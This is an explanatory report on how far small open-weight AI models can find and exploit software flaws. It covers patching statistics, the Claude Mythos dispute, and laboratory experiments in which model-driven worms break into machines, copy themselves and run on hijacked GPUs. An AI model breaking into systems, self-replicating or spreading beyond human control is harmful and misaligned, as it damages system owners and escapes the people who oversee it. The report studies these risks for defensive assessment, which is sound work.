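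Neither source provides a value for the "share with a usable weakness" in the formula for expected loss. If 31% of breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability, the share of organisations that have an exploitable vulnerability could still be higher or lower than 31%.

Mandiant found that criminals increasingly split attacks between one group that breaks in and another that takes over the access and does the damage. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than eight hours. In 2025 it was 22 seconds, according to SecurityWeek, probably because the first group's software often installs the second group's automatically. Weak AIs have difficulty with long attacks, but one that could manage only the first stage might still be useful to criminals who can manage the rest. However, Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and it blamed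 most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures.

### How long do known flaws stay open?

CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used had 1,526 entries in February 2026. Organisations have a strong reason to repair these flaws first, but Verizon found that they had fully repaired only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities that scanners found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Another 58% were repaired on only some of the affected machines, and 16% on none. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

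*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a larger dataset from Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanners. It contains more than a billion records over four years, each representing one listed flaw on one system. Repairs slowed in the 2025 data, with 35% of flaws still open four weeks after detection, compared with 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million, looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

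These numbers probably understate the problem for the worst-maintained machines, because they only cover organisations that have scanned their networks for vulnerabilities, which are already making some effort. On the other hand, some open flaws may be of no use to an attacker, because the machine may be behind a firewall or hold nothing helpful.

Weak passwords can go unfixed for longer than software flaws. Verizon examined cloud accounts at companies that supply services to other organisations. These suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Only 23% of them had fully fixed missing or faulty multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

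Attackers still try to exploit old vulnerabilities. Verizon obtained data on 991 vulnerabilities from CISA's list that somebody had tried to exploit in the previous year. Nearly half were attacked almost constantly, on 96% of days on average. Of those, 80% dated from before 2024, so owners of the affected systems had had about two years to install a patch.

Other old flaws do fall out of use. The chance that attackers will return to a vulnerability drops by about half after 30 days without attacks, and after a year it is roughly the same as for a vulnerability nobody has ever exploited. Verizon attributes this to attackers being able to maintain only so many exploits and scanning systems at once, and adds that AI could remove this limit. A mediocre AI could make a real contribution by keeping thousands of neglected exploits working, which would not require it to invent anything.

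### How soon do attackers use new flaws?

Sometimes system owners have no time to react. In 2025, attackers used 29% of known exploited vulnerabilities before public disclosure, according to an analysis that Verizon cites. Mandiant estimates that exploitation began on average seven days before the patch or public disclosure, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary by another security company, Positive Technologies.

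The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that spies had secretly used for months could make it negative even if attackers exploited most of the others later. It also reflects skilled attackers more than weak ones, since somebody has to find a flaw before using it in secret.

A weak attacker usually has to wait until a description of a flaw or a working exploit for it becomes public. WannaCry struck four weeks after EternalBlue leaked. If a similar worm struck today four weeks after scanners first detected the flaw it used, and owners patched that flaw at the average speed in the Qualys data, about a third of the instances of that flaw would remain unpatched. Faster patching by the best organisations would not help much, because the worm would spread through the others.

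### Why do owners leave known weaknesses in place?

The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between whether WannaCry infected an NHS trust and how inspectors had rated its leadership, although the inspectors had not looked closely at cybersecurity. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some had grown through mergers and were running many versions of Windows at once.

Outdated software is a particular problem when it is built into expensive equipment. Some NHS scanners ran Windows XP, and hospitals will not replace a working MRI machine just because its operating system is out of date. Hospitals could not update these machines themselves and depended on the manufacturers, whose support was often poor. They could have disconnected the machines from the network, but staff might then have had to carry results by hand.

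Nobody clearly had both the duty and the power to fix the NHS's weaknesses. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and every one failed, but it could not order them to fix the problems. The Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed its advice. Outsourcing creates similar confusion in companies. Third parties played some part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 30% a year earlier, and a customer usually cannot patch its supplier's servers.

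Repairs also take staff time, and the work is growing faster than the number of staff. The Qualys dataset contained 68.7 million records of listed flaws in 2022 and 527.3 million in 2025, from a similar number of organisations. In each year, 60% to 70% were still open after a week, despite better tools and pressure from regulators. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem among people who receive reports of new flaws. Some programmes that reward such reports, including one for the widely used cURL software, have closed because they could not handle the volume.

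The reason these weaknesses persist that is hardest to fix is what economists call an externality, where the people who could easily prevent the harm don't suffer it. A camera hijacked by Mirai usually keeps working, so its owner may never notice, and its maker has already been paid. The harm falls on the operators of a website that neither has heard of, who can't change the camera's password. Advice to owners does little because they lose nothing by ignoring it.

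System owners can fix weaknesses quickly when an attack causes visible losses to them or to organisations like them. Two days after WannaCry struck, 44% of England's general practices had the necessary patches. Verizon found a similar pattern in cloud services, where 37% of organisations had an administrator account without multifactor authentication on general platforms, compared with 14% on Snowflake, a data-storage service whose customers had recently suffered a well-publicised series of thefts.

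## Can small models find and exploit flaws?

A weak AI improves on a fixed program such as Mirai only if it can work out how to attack a machine that differs from the last one. Tests published in 2024 suggested that only a frontier model could do this.

### The evidence from 2024 and 2025

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each model had the public description of the flaw, a web browser and a command line. With five attempts per flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, exploited none.

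Only 40% of GPT-4's individual runs succeeded, so repeated attempts helped a lot. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time, which is close to the observed 87%. A successful exploit cost about $8.80, while the researchers estimated that a human expert would cost roughly $25. But when Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of them.

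OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as possible, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and trained the model further on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by an amount that could have been chance, and was still below that of o3, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of five small simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues expected a human professional to manage all five.

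They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching for flaws in a downloaded copy of some software might be able to make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of cyber risk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI was judging its own product, but its researchers published their methods and limitations, including that they used only simple harnesses and had no real zero-days in their training data.

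These results are now mainly of historical interest. Fang and colleagues thought the weaker models had failed largely because they were bad at using tools. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up too early, which had little to do with security. Developers want to fix such problems anyway, because they also make a model worse at ordinary office work. By spring 2026, a model running on a single GPU could break into a server with one easy flaw in a third of its runs in the self-replication test by Air and colleagues.

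### Small models against a practice website

In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026), who works for the security consultancy TrustedSec, tested six models that a person can run on their own server. Five had between 24 and 32 billion parameters and the sixth had about 87 billion. The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for security training. Each model made 100 attempts at each of eight tasks, for a total of 4,800 runs. The tasks included getting past a login page, downloading restricted files and looking at another customer's basket.

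The six models did much better than McGrath had expected. Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 98.5% of its runs, and the weakest model, Qwen3 32B, in 85.4%. The largest model came fourth. Each model had little more than a tool for sending web requests and a one-line instruction. A more helpful harness would probably have raised the scores.

Other features of the test made the scores too high. All six models already knew about Juice Shop from their training. McGrath's software also checked only whether the right text appeared in the website's reply, not how the model had obtained it. One task was supposed to require forging a login token, but the models passed it 98.5% of the time without ever forging one. They logged in as an administrator by another route and used the real token. Without this task, the overall success rate would fall only from 92.6% to 91.7%, but at least one other task used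 the same check.

McGrath planned 30 tasks but dropped most of them, often for good reasons, such as a tool that could not send the necessary request. The dropped tasks included three that required extracting data from a database over many dependent steps. Qwen3.5 27B, which came second overall, failed all 256 attempts at these. McGrath concludes that local models are reliable at single-step attacks and fail at long ones. His results support the first claim well for a familiar and undefended target, but the second rests on one model in a very basic harness, which had no way of keeping notes. When he gave the same eight tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved them all in under ten minutes.

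The models could often describe attacks that they couldn't reliably carry out. Qwen3-Coder could explain how to view another customer's basket, but it kept requesting its own and succeeded only 57% of the time. McGrath also dropped three smaller models early because they could not operate the tools reliably. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also featured in a much more public argument that month.

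### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days and described a few in detail. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let an attacker take full control of some machines over a network without logging in. Another was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security.

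If much weaker models could do the same, restricting access to Mythos would achieve little. Stanislav Fort makes roughly this argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. He showed eight small or cheap models the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, has about 20 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time, and costs $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of words). The eight also included DeepSeek R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters.

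Other writers quickly took up the result. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that AISLE replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller and cheaper models. The Decoder ran its article under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such claims go well beyond what AISLE tested. It also notes that Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE.

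The argument conflated three skills: recognising a flaw in code that someone else has picked out, finding the flaw among millions of lines, and building an exploit that works. AISLE's first experiment tested only recognition, apart from a few questions about how an exploit might work.

### Recognising a flaw

AISLE made recognition easier by telling the models where the function's input came from. Its prompt for the OpenBSD flaw included a hint about the kind of arithmetic error involved, but most of the models still failed. Gpt-oss-120b explained the whole flaw and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, concluded that the OpenBSD code was secure. Anthropic had called the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD one quite subtle. Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged" frontier, meaning that success at one security task is a poor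 predictor of success at another.

A reader, Chase Brower, raised a more damaging objection. He gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it reported a flaw there too. AISLE then tried six models on both versions, three times each. The models were right every time on the flawed code, but 12 of their 18 answers on the repaired code were false alarms. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave a false alarm on every run of the repaired code, and only gpt-oss-120b was always right.

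This makes the original result much less impressive, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight. Small models can sometimes recognize safe code, however. In another AISLE test, gpt-oss-20b correctly cleared a short program that only looked dangerous, while several much larger models got it wrong, though that exercise is well known and was probably in the models' training data. The repaired FreeBSD function was an unusually difficult test because it differed from the flawed one by a single added check, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code should be lower than two in three.

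### Finding a flaw in a large program

Semgrep, which also sells software for finding flaws, tried to get closer to Anthropic's conditions. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. It tested three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two it classed as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus), eight times each.

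None of the models was reliable. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs but made it the main finding only once, and the other four models never did. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 chose the right function and partly explained the flaw in two of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else.

The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. All three flagship models then identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Qwen did so in seven out of eight, although none of the explanations was complete. Semgrep's summary, that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", is therefore harsher than the results in its tables. Those results do show that most of the difficulty lay in narrowing the search. They are weaker evidence about small models, because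 Semgrep did not test any of the smallest ones from AISLE's experiment. Semgrep's conditions also differed from those of Anthropic, which ran many copies of Mythos in parallel and let them execute the code they were studying.

AISLE responded by building a harness to narrow the search automatically. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that goes through a program one file at a time. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the program for relevant code. The scanner cannot run anything. AISLE first tried it on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. Three models took both this test and the earlier one with the isolated function. The table gives each model's correct answers out of three.

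| Model | Flawed function | Repaired function | Flawed file, with scanner | Repaired file, with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b stopped raising the false alarm and still found the real flaw twice. Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, but this is good evidence that a small model can find at least one serious flaw without being told which function to check. OpenAI had released both gpt-oss models months before the flaw became public, so they cannot have memorised it. However, AISLE already knew the kind of flaw when it wrote the scanner's instructions, and tuned them for that general kind. Also, on the repaired file, an answer counted as correct if it did not report this particular flaw, even if it raised other false alarms.

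AISLE then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, on the core of FreeBSD, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. AISLE ranked them and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of stronger coding assistants, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and AISLE reported a 26-year-old memory error to the security team, which had not yet judged how serious it was. All the scans and tests cost less than $100 in model fees.

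In the post, Fort does not claim that the scanner rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and says it would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A cheap model with a good harness therefore seems able to find some new flaws in important software, but not the harder ones. Experts built this harness and checked its output.

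### What can the vendors' scorecards tell us?

Later comparisons between Mythos and its rivals are mixed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a Mythos scan of curl, the data-transfer program he maintains. Several other AI tools had already checked curl. His team accepted only one of the scan's five "confirmed" findings as a vulnerability, and it was minor. Three were false alarms. But the Effective Altruism Forum essay points out that curl is small and exceptionally well checked, and that Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed in April 2026.

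Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claims that his company, AISLE, matches Anthropic's Mythos at finding zero-days. He counts three publicly credited flaws for each company in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE and one for Anthropic in an April release of OpenSSL. These are real flaws that the software's maintainers accepted, but the count does not adjust for how hard each company looked. AISLE's commercial system also uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's, so its record is not evidence about small models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* is not evidence about small models either, because it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the strongest models then available to the public.

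Semgrep eventually got to test Mythos itself. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one common kind of website flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records because the site never checks whose they are. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four programs. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds.

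| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not known |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Semgrep's results do not show that GLM 5.2 is better at hacking than Mythos, because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it scored those results by a different method. Performance also depended on the harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst.

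Semgrep, whose customers are defenders, treats DeepSeek V4 Flash as a failure because it missed 93% of the flaws. An attacker might still find it useful, because an attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find them all. The model is very cheap, and it found about ten flaws with few false alarms. However, it had the source code, which an attacker often lacks for a company's private website.

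### Why false alarms limit cheap scanning

High precision is hard to keep up in a large search, because nearly all of the code is sound. Let *p* be the share of functions with a real flaw, *s* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of sound functions that it flags by mistake. Then:

*share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which ten have a serious flaw, and a model flags nine of the ten. (These numbers are invented.)

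| Sound functions flagged by mistake | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

If an expert who charges $50 an hour needs half an hour to check each alarm, checking costs $2,800 per real flaw in the first row and about $53 in the last. The scan itself might cost a few dollars, so a model a hundred times cheaper saves almost nothing unless it is also accurate. Checking also requires expertise that an unskilled attacker lacks. AISLE could keep its own checking manageable by looking only at the top of its ranked list, but it missed any real flaws further down.

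Running the model several times and keeping only the findings that recur removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave the same wrong answer about the repaired FreeBSD function three times.

An attacker can weed out false alarms by automatically testing each reported flaw. Semgrep's *Mythos*, an essay by the company's founder, calls a working exploit an "oracle" because it shows that the flaw is real without anyone having to read the model's reasoning. Trying exploits on a private copy of the software takes only computing time, but this method requires a model that can build exploits.

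False alarms are much less of a problem with known vulnerabilities. The attacker only has to check whether a particular machine has a flaw that someone else has already described, rather than search 10,000 functions for an undiscovered one. If 2% of machines have the flaw, and the model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, then about 65% of its alarms are real. Where a ready-made exploit exists, the attacker can simply try it.

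### Building a working exploit

The evidence for small models is weakest on building exploits. AISLE told several models what protections FreeBSD had and asked how they would exploit the flaw. Their answers were mostly sensible, although gpt-oss-20b referred to parts of the system that do not exist. AISLE then pointed out that a full exploit would not fit in the space available. Mythos had solved this problem by delivering its exploit in pieces. None of the models thought of that, though several proposed other solutions. Nobody tested any of the models' ideas, so they may not work. Fort accepts that this kind of inventive engineering may need a model like Mythos, and when he later claimed to match Mythos, he explicitly excluded exploits.

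Even a model near the frontier can be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found a number of vulnerabilities in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. These figures come from a developer promoting its own product, but they are consistent with Semgrep's view that Mythos's biggest advance was in exploits. Since Opus 4.6 nearly always failed, a model that runs on a single GPU would probably do no better against a modern browser.

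Browsers are among the best-protected programs in common use, and a neglected website is a much easier target. Exploits range from months of work by specialists to a single carefully worded web request. McGrath's small models could usually write such a request for a practice site. Fort argues that defenders can repair a flaw without an exploit. An attacker needs one, so a weak AI that cannot build its own is limited to easy flaws and published exploits. A good harness can help it use these over a long attack, as in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues.

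## Can a small model drive a worm that spreads by itself?

WannaCry and NotPetya could use only the methods built into them. A worm driven by a language model could examine each machine, find its vulnerabilities and choose an attack to match. It would also have to install a copy of itself on the machine and start it, with nobody to help if something went wrong.

By June 2026, two research teams had reported that open-weight models small enough to run on a single GPU could complete every step of self-replication in a laboratory. In 2025, even frontier models had seemed unable to do this. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five of them with RepliBench, which splits self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power and stealing a model's parameters. The models showed many of these skills but did not yet pose a credible threat.

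### The Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested their worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, without any retraining. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy on a machine inside the network, gave it no information about the other machines, and left it alone for seven days.

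They had planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were known vulnerabilities, including the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited. Others were general mistakes, such as default passwords, and the worm had to work out its own attacks for these.

| Stage | Machines per run, on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
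| Installed and started a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 88% of machines taken over |

The worm therefore copied itself to about 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues also write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure, but it appears to be a mistake. The worm took over 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of machines with a correctly identified weakness, gives 73.8%.

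The model was much better at recognising weaknesses than at exploiting them. In 66% of the failed break-ins, it found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but made a mechanical error, such as misplacing a quotation mark or failing to use the result of one step in the next. In another 25%, it identified the type of flaw but could not find the part of the machine that had it. McGrath's small models also had trouble carrying out attacks that they could describe.

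Unfamiliar websites were particularly hard for the model, which often invented pages and wasted time trying to use them. Counting every machine equally, it succeeded in between 34% and 49% of attempts at attacking websites, using passwords to break in, and gaining higher permissions on Windows, compared with 72% for gaining higher permissions on Linux. The website result suggests that the success rates above 85% in McGrath's test owed a lot to the models' familiarity with his practice shop.

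When one copy of the worm failed to break into a machine, another could try later. Retrying helped, but the attempts were not independent. The worm succeeded in 44% of all attempts. When the researchers averaged by machine, its success rate was 52% for known vulnerabilities and 55% for general weaknesses. These averages are higher because many of the failed attempts were on the hardest machines. After a week of retries, the worm had still not taken over about ten of the 33 machines.

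The researchers also tested the worm on three extra machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). The harness could look up public information about recent flaws, and for two of the three, that information included instructions for exploiting them. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can follow new instructions, which is much easier than inventing an exploit. Even so, this ability could make the weeks between disclosure and repair more dangerous.

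### What the harness adds

Guan and colleagues explain their results by separating a model's stored knowledge from the quality of its decisions. A small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, so it may correctly identify a website's database as open to attack but lack the knowledge to write the necessary request. It also has a short working memory. A harness can make up for both problems by storing what the model has discovered and giving it the relevant facts when it needs them.

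The Toronto harness did this and also restricted what the model could do. It divided an attack into stages and checked that the model had finished each one before letting it start the next. It prompted the model for a plan, then used a second call to the model to compare that plan with earlier failures. It also forced a change of approach after repeated failures, because the model did not reliably detect that it was stuck.

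The harness did much of the work of copying the worm to a new machine. Without special tools, the model consistently made errors when installing the software that the worm needed. The researchers then wrote tools to handle the routine parts of the installation, leaving the model to deal with exceptions such as missing permissions. With these tools, the worm reached its 88% success rate.

A criminal would also have to work out how to build a good harness, since Guan and colleagues withheld the important details of theirs from the published paper. But somebody only has to do this once, because people with much less skill could use the harness if its creators shared or sold it, as with Mirai.

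Guan and colleagues argue that harness design, rather than model capability, is now the main limit on such attacks, but their own results don't fully support this. The model's faulty code caused most of the failed break-ins, even though the harness was designed to prevent mistakes. In the self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, replacing a model with a newer one in the same harness sometimes made a very large difference.

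### Breaking in and copying the model

In that experiment, a model had to break into a server and install a working AI model there. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 overall, but the results for each stage show more clearly where the models had trouble. The percentages below exclude refusals. The Claude models installed a Qwen model instead of themselves.

| Model | Runs | Gained full control | Copied the model files | Got the copy working |
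|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The first two models have the same number of parameters and used the same harness, but only the newer one produced a working copy. The two Claude models also shared a harness, and both nearly always broke in, but Opus 4.6 was far better at moving a huge set of files and getting it to run, a skill with many legitimate uses. An outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that this rate of improvement was the new part of the study.

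Air and colleagues ran the Qwen models in general-purpose coding harnesses that they had not tailored to the task. So an attacker may not need a harness as elaborate as the Toronto one if the targets are easy enough. These targets were very easy. Each website even exposed login details for its own server, which the researchers acknowledge is rare in practice.

The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India to test whether the copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one set of instructions and did not intervene again. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself and its instructions there, and started the copy, which attacked the third. The copy on the third attacked the fourth. Each target had a different flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with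 the last copy ready to continue.

This shows that such a chain is possible, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often a chain would succeed. If each of the three steps had an independent one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed about 4% of the time. In a more controlled test with a larger Qwen model, copies attacking a second target succeeded in 9% of runs, and copies attacking a third succeeded in 6%.

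Each machine in the chain also attacked only one other machine, at an address the researchers had supplied. For a worm to grow, its copies must find their own targets and each produce more than one new copy on average.

### Running on stolen computing power

A traditional worm needs so little computing power that it can run on almost any machine it infects, but a language model needs much more. The Toronto worm therefore installed the model only on hijacked machines with a suitable GPU. Copies of the worm on weaker devices sent prompts to one of these machines and acted on the output. If that machine stopped responding, they could switch to another.

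The victims supply the hardware and electricity, so after the release each new infection costs the attacker nothing. In the earlier invented example, a criminal paid 50 cents for each target tried. If each attempt were free, it would be worthwhile to attack even people expected to yield only a few cents.

Even when computing power costs the attacker nothing, its limited supply can restrict how fast a worm spreads. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of answers from the model for each target, and all its copies had to share the available GPUs.

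The main Toronto runs did not fully test this idea. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so they let every copy of the worm use a shared pool of GPUs. Five of the 33 machines were treated as having GPUs, and after taking one over, the worm could start more copies without installing a model there. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, it installed the model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

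The researchers say that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster but did not raise its overall success rate, because a copy that fails to install the model can keep using GPUs that the worm already controls. This assumes that the copy can still reach them. At the start of each run, the worm relied on GPUs outside the company's network, which the researchers assumed it had hijacked earlier. The forty-person firm probably owns no data-centre GPU, so a worm inside its network would depend entirely on a connection to outside GPUs, which a strict firewall could block.

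The number of suitable machines matters less than how many of them are poorly protected. Guan and colleagues note that the two types of GPU they used belong to classes that have sold in the millions. But Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that are both reachable and easy to break into would probably be the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory. They did not test whether their models could find any. The supply of suitable machines may grow, since more and more consumer devices can run language models, as the Toronto group notes on its website, cleverhans.

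### When does a worm keep spreading?

Whether a worm spreads or dies out depends on how many new infections each infected machine causes before somebody cleans it up:

*new infections per machine = attempts before clean-up × chance that an attempt succeeds*

Suppose a tenth of attempts succeed (an invented figure). If each infected machine makes 8 attempts before its owner removes the worm, it causes 0.8 new infections on average. A hundred infected machines then lead to 80 more, those lead to 64, and so on, until the outbreak dies out after about 500 infections in total. If each machine makes 16 attempts instead, it causes 1.6 new infections on average. The hundred machines then lead to 160 more, those lead to 256, and the tenth round alone adds about 11,000.

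A worm can keep growing only if each infected machine infects more than one other on average, as with an infectious disease. A worm just below that threshold may need only a slightly better model, or slightly slower defenders, to go from a minor nuisance to a large outbreak. Luck matters when there are few copies. If all attempts are independent, a worm that averages 1.6 new infections per machine but starts on a single machine still dies out about a third of the time. Growth also slows as the worm runs out of machines it can infect.

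The chance that an attempt to spread succeeds depends heavily on how common weaknesses are. Every machine in the Toronto network had one. There, 44% of attempts gained administrator access, and the worm could install a copy on 88% of those machines. This gives a success rate of about 39%, so three attempts per copy would have been enough for the worm to grow. If only 5% of machines had a weakness the worm could use, the rate would be about 2%, and each copy would need to make more than 50 attempts before anyone removed it.

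The Toronto worm was slow. Taking over 23 machines at a success rate of 44% requires roughly 50 attempts. These were spread over a week in which the number of copies rose to about 20, so the average copy made less than one attempt a day. At that speed, a single copy would need more than seven weeks to make 50 attempts. Air and colleagues cite a Mandiant estimate that a typical organisation detects an intruder after 10 days, so a worm like this would probably die out in a network where only one machine in twenty had a usable weakness.

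That estimate is rough and could underestimate the worm. The copies were sharing GPUs and running out of targets, and a worm might be able to move on quickly from machines without an obvious weakness. Palisade's models needed 30 to 60 minutes for each replication. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in 10 days, and only one would need to succeed to keep the outbreak going. However, this speed applies to servers with one easy flaw and a powerful GPU.

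The Toronto results also show little sign of accelerating growth. If each copy makes more copies at a steady rate, the number of infections should rise faster and faster at first. Instead, it rose in roughly a straight line and then slowed, taking about five days to reach half the network. The shared GPUs may have slowed the spread, and a network of 33 machines may be too small for acceleration to show.

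WannaCry crossed the threshold in another way, because EternalBlue worked on so many machines that the worm didn't need to examine its targets. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the research organisation GovAI call such tools "elite exploits" and argue that developing them is the main obstacle to releasing a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya. Most of the experts and forecasters they surveyed agreed that developing them is much harder than the other tasks, often by a factor of ten or more, though each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents.

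A small model almost certainly could not develop an elite exploit, but the Toronto worm suggests that it might not need one. It can use ordinary weaknesses instead, a different one on each machine if necessary, so patching any single flaw would not stop the worm. But the worm spreads without the speed that made WannaCry so damaging, which gives defenders days to respond. An attacker who got hold of a leaked elite exploit could also combine the two methods. The exploit would infect unpatched machines quickly, and the model could then look for other ways into the patched ones, much as NotPetya did with stolen passwords.

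If a model made such worms practical, some people would probably be willing to release them. According to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, and some of these worms infected tens of millions of systems. The recent major attacks have come from states. Halstead and Righetti attribute this change to better security rather than to a lack of willing individuals.

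### Would it work against a defended network?

The Toronto network had no active defender. The researchers assumed a victim who keeps ordinary logs but does not act on them. They installed no antivirus software, active firewall or software to detect attacks on individual machines. Nobody disconnected infected computers. Every machine could connect directly to every other, a flat layout that the researchers call a worst case for the defender.

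The experiment therefore measured how often a small model's attempts succeed against weak machines, but not how many attempts a copy can make before somebody removes it. The spread threshold depends on both. Air and colleagues also left out defences. Their websites had no limit on login attempts and no system for spotting intruders.

Defenders could have noticed the Toronto worm's unusual network connections and its repeated use of the same stolen passwords on different machines. A worm that brings its own model also has to move a lot of data. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiment is about 119 gigabytes. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between speed and stealth, since transferring a model to each new device leaves a visible trace on the network. But these transfers may stand out less at companies that work with AI,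 which routinely move files this large and also have the GPUs an attacker would want.

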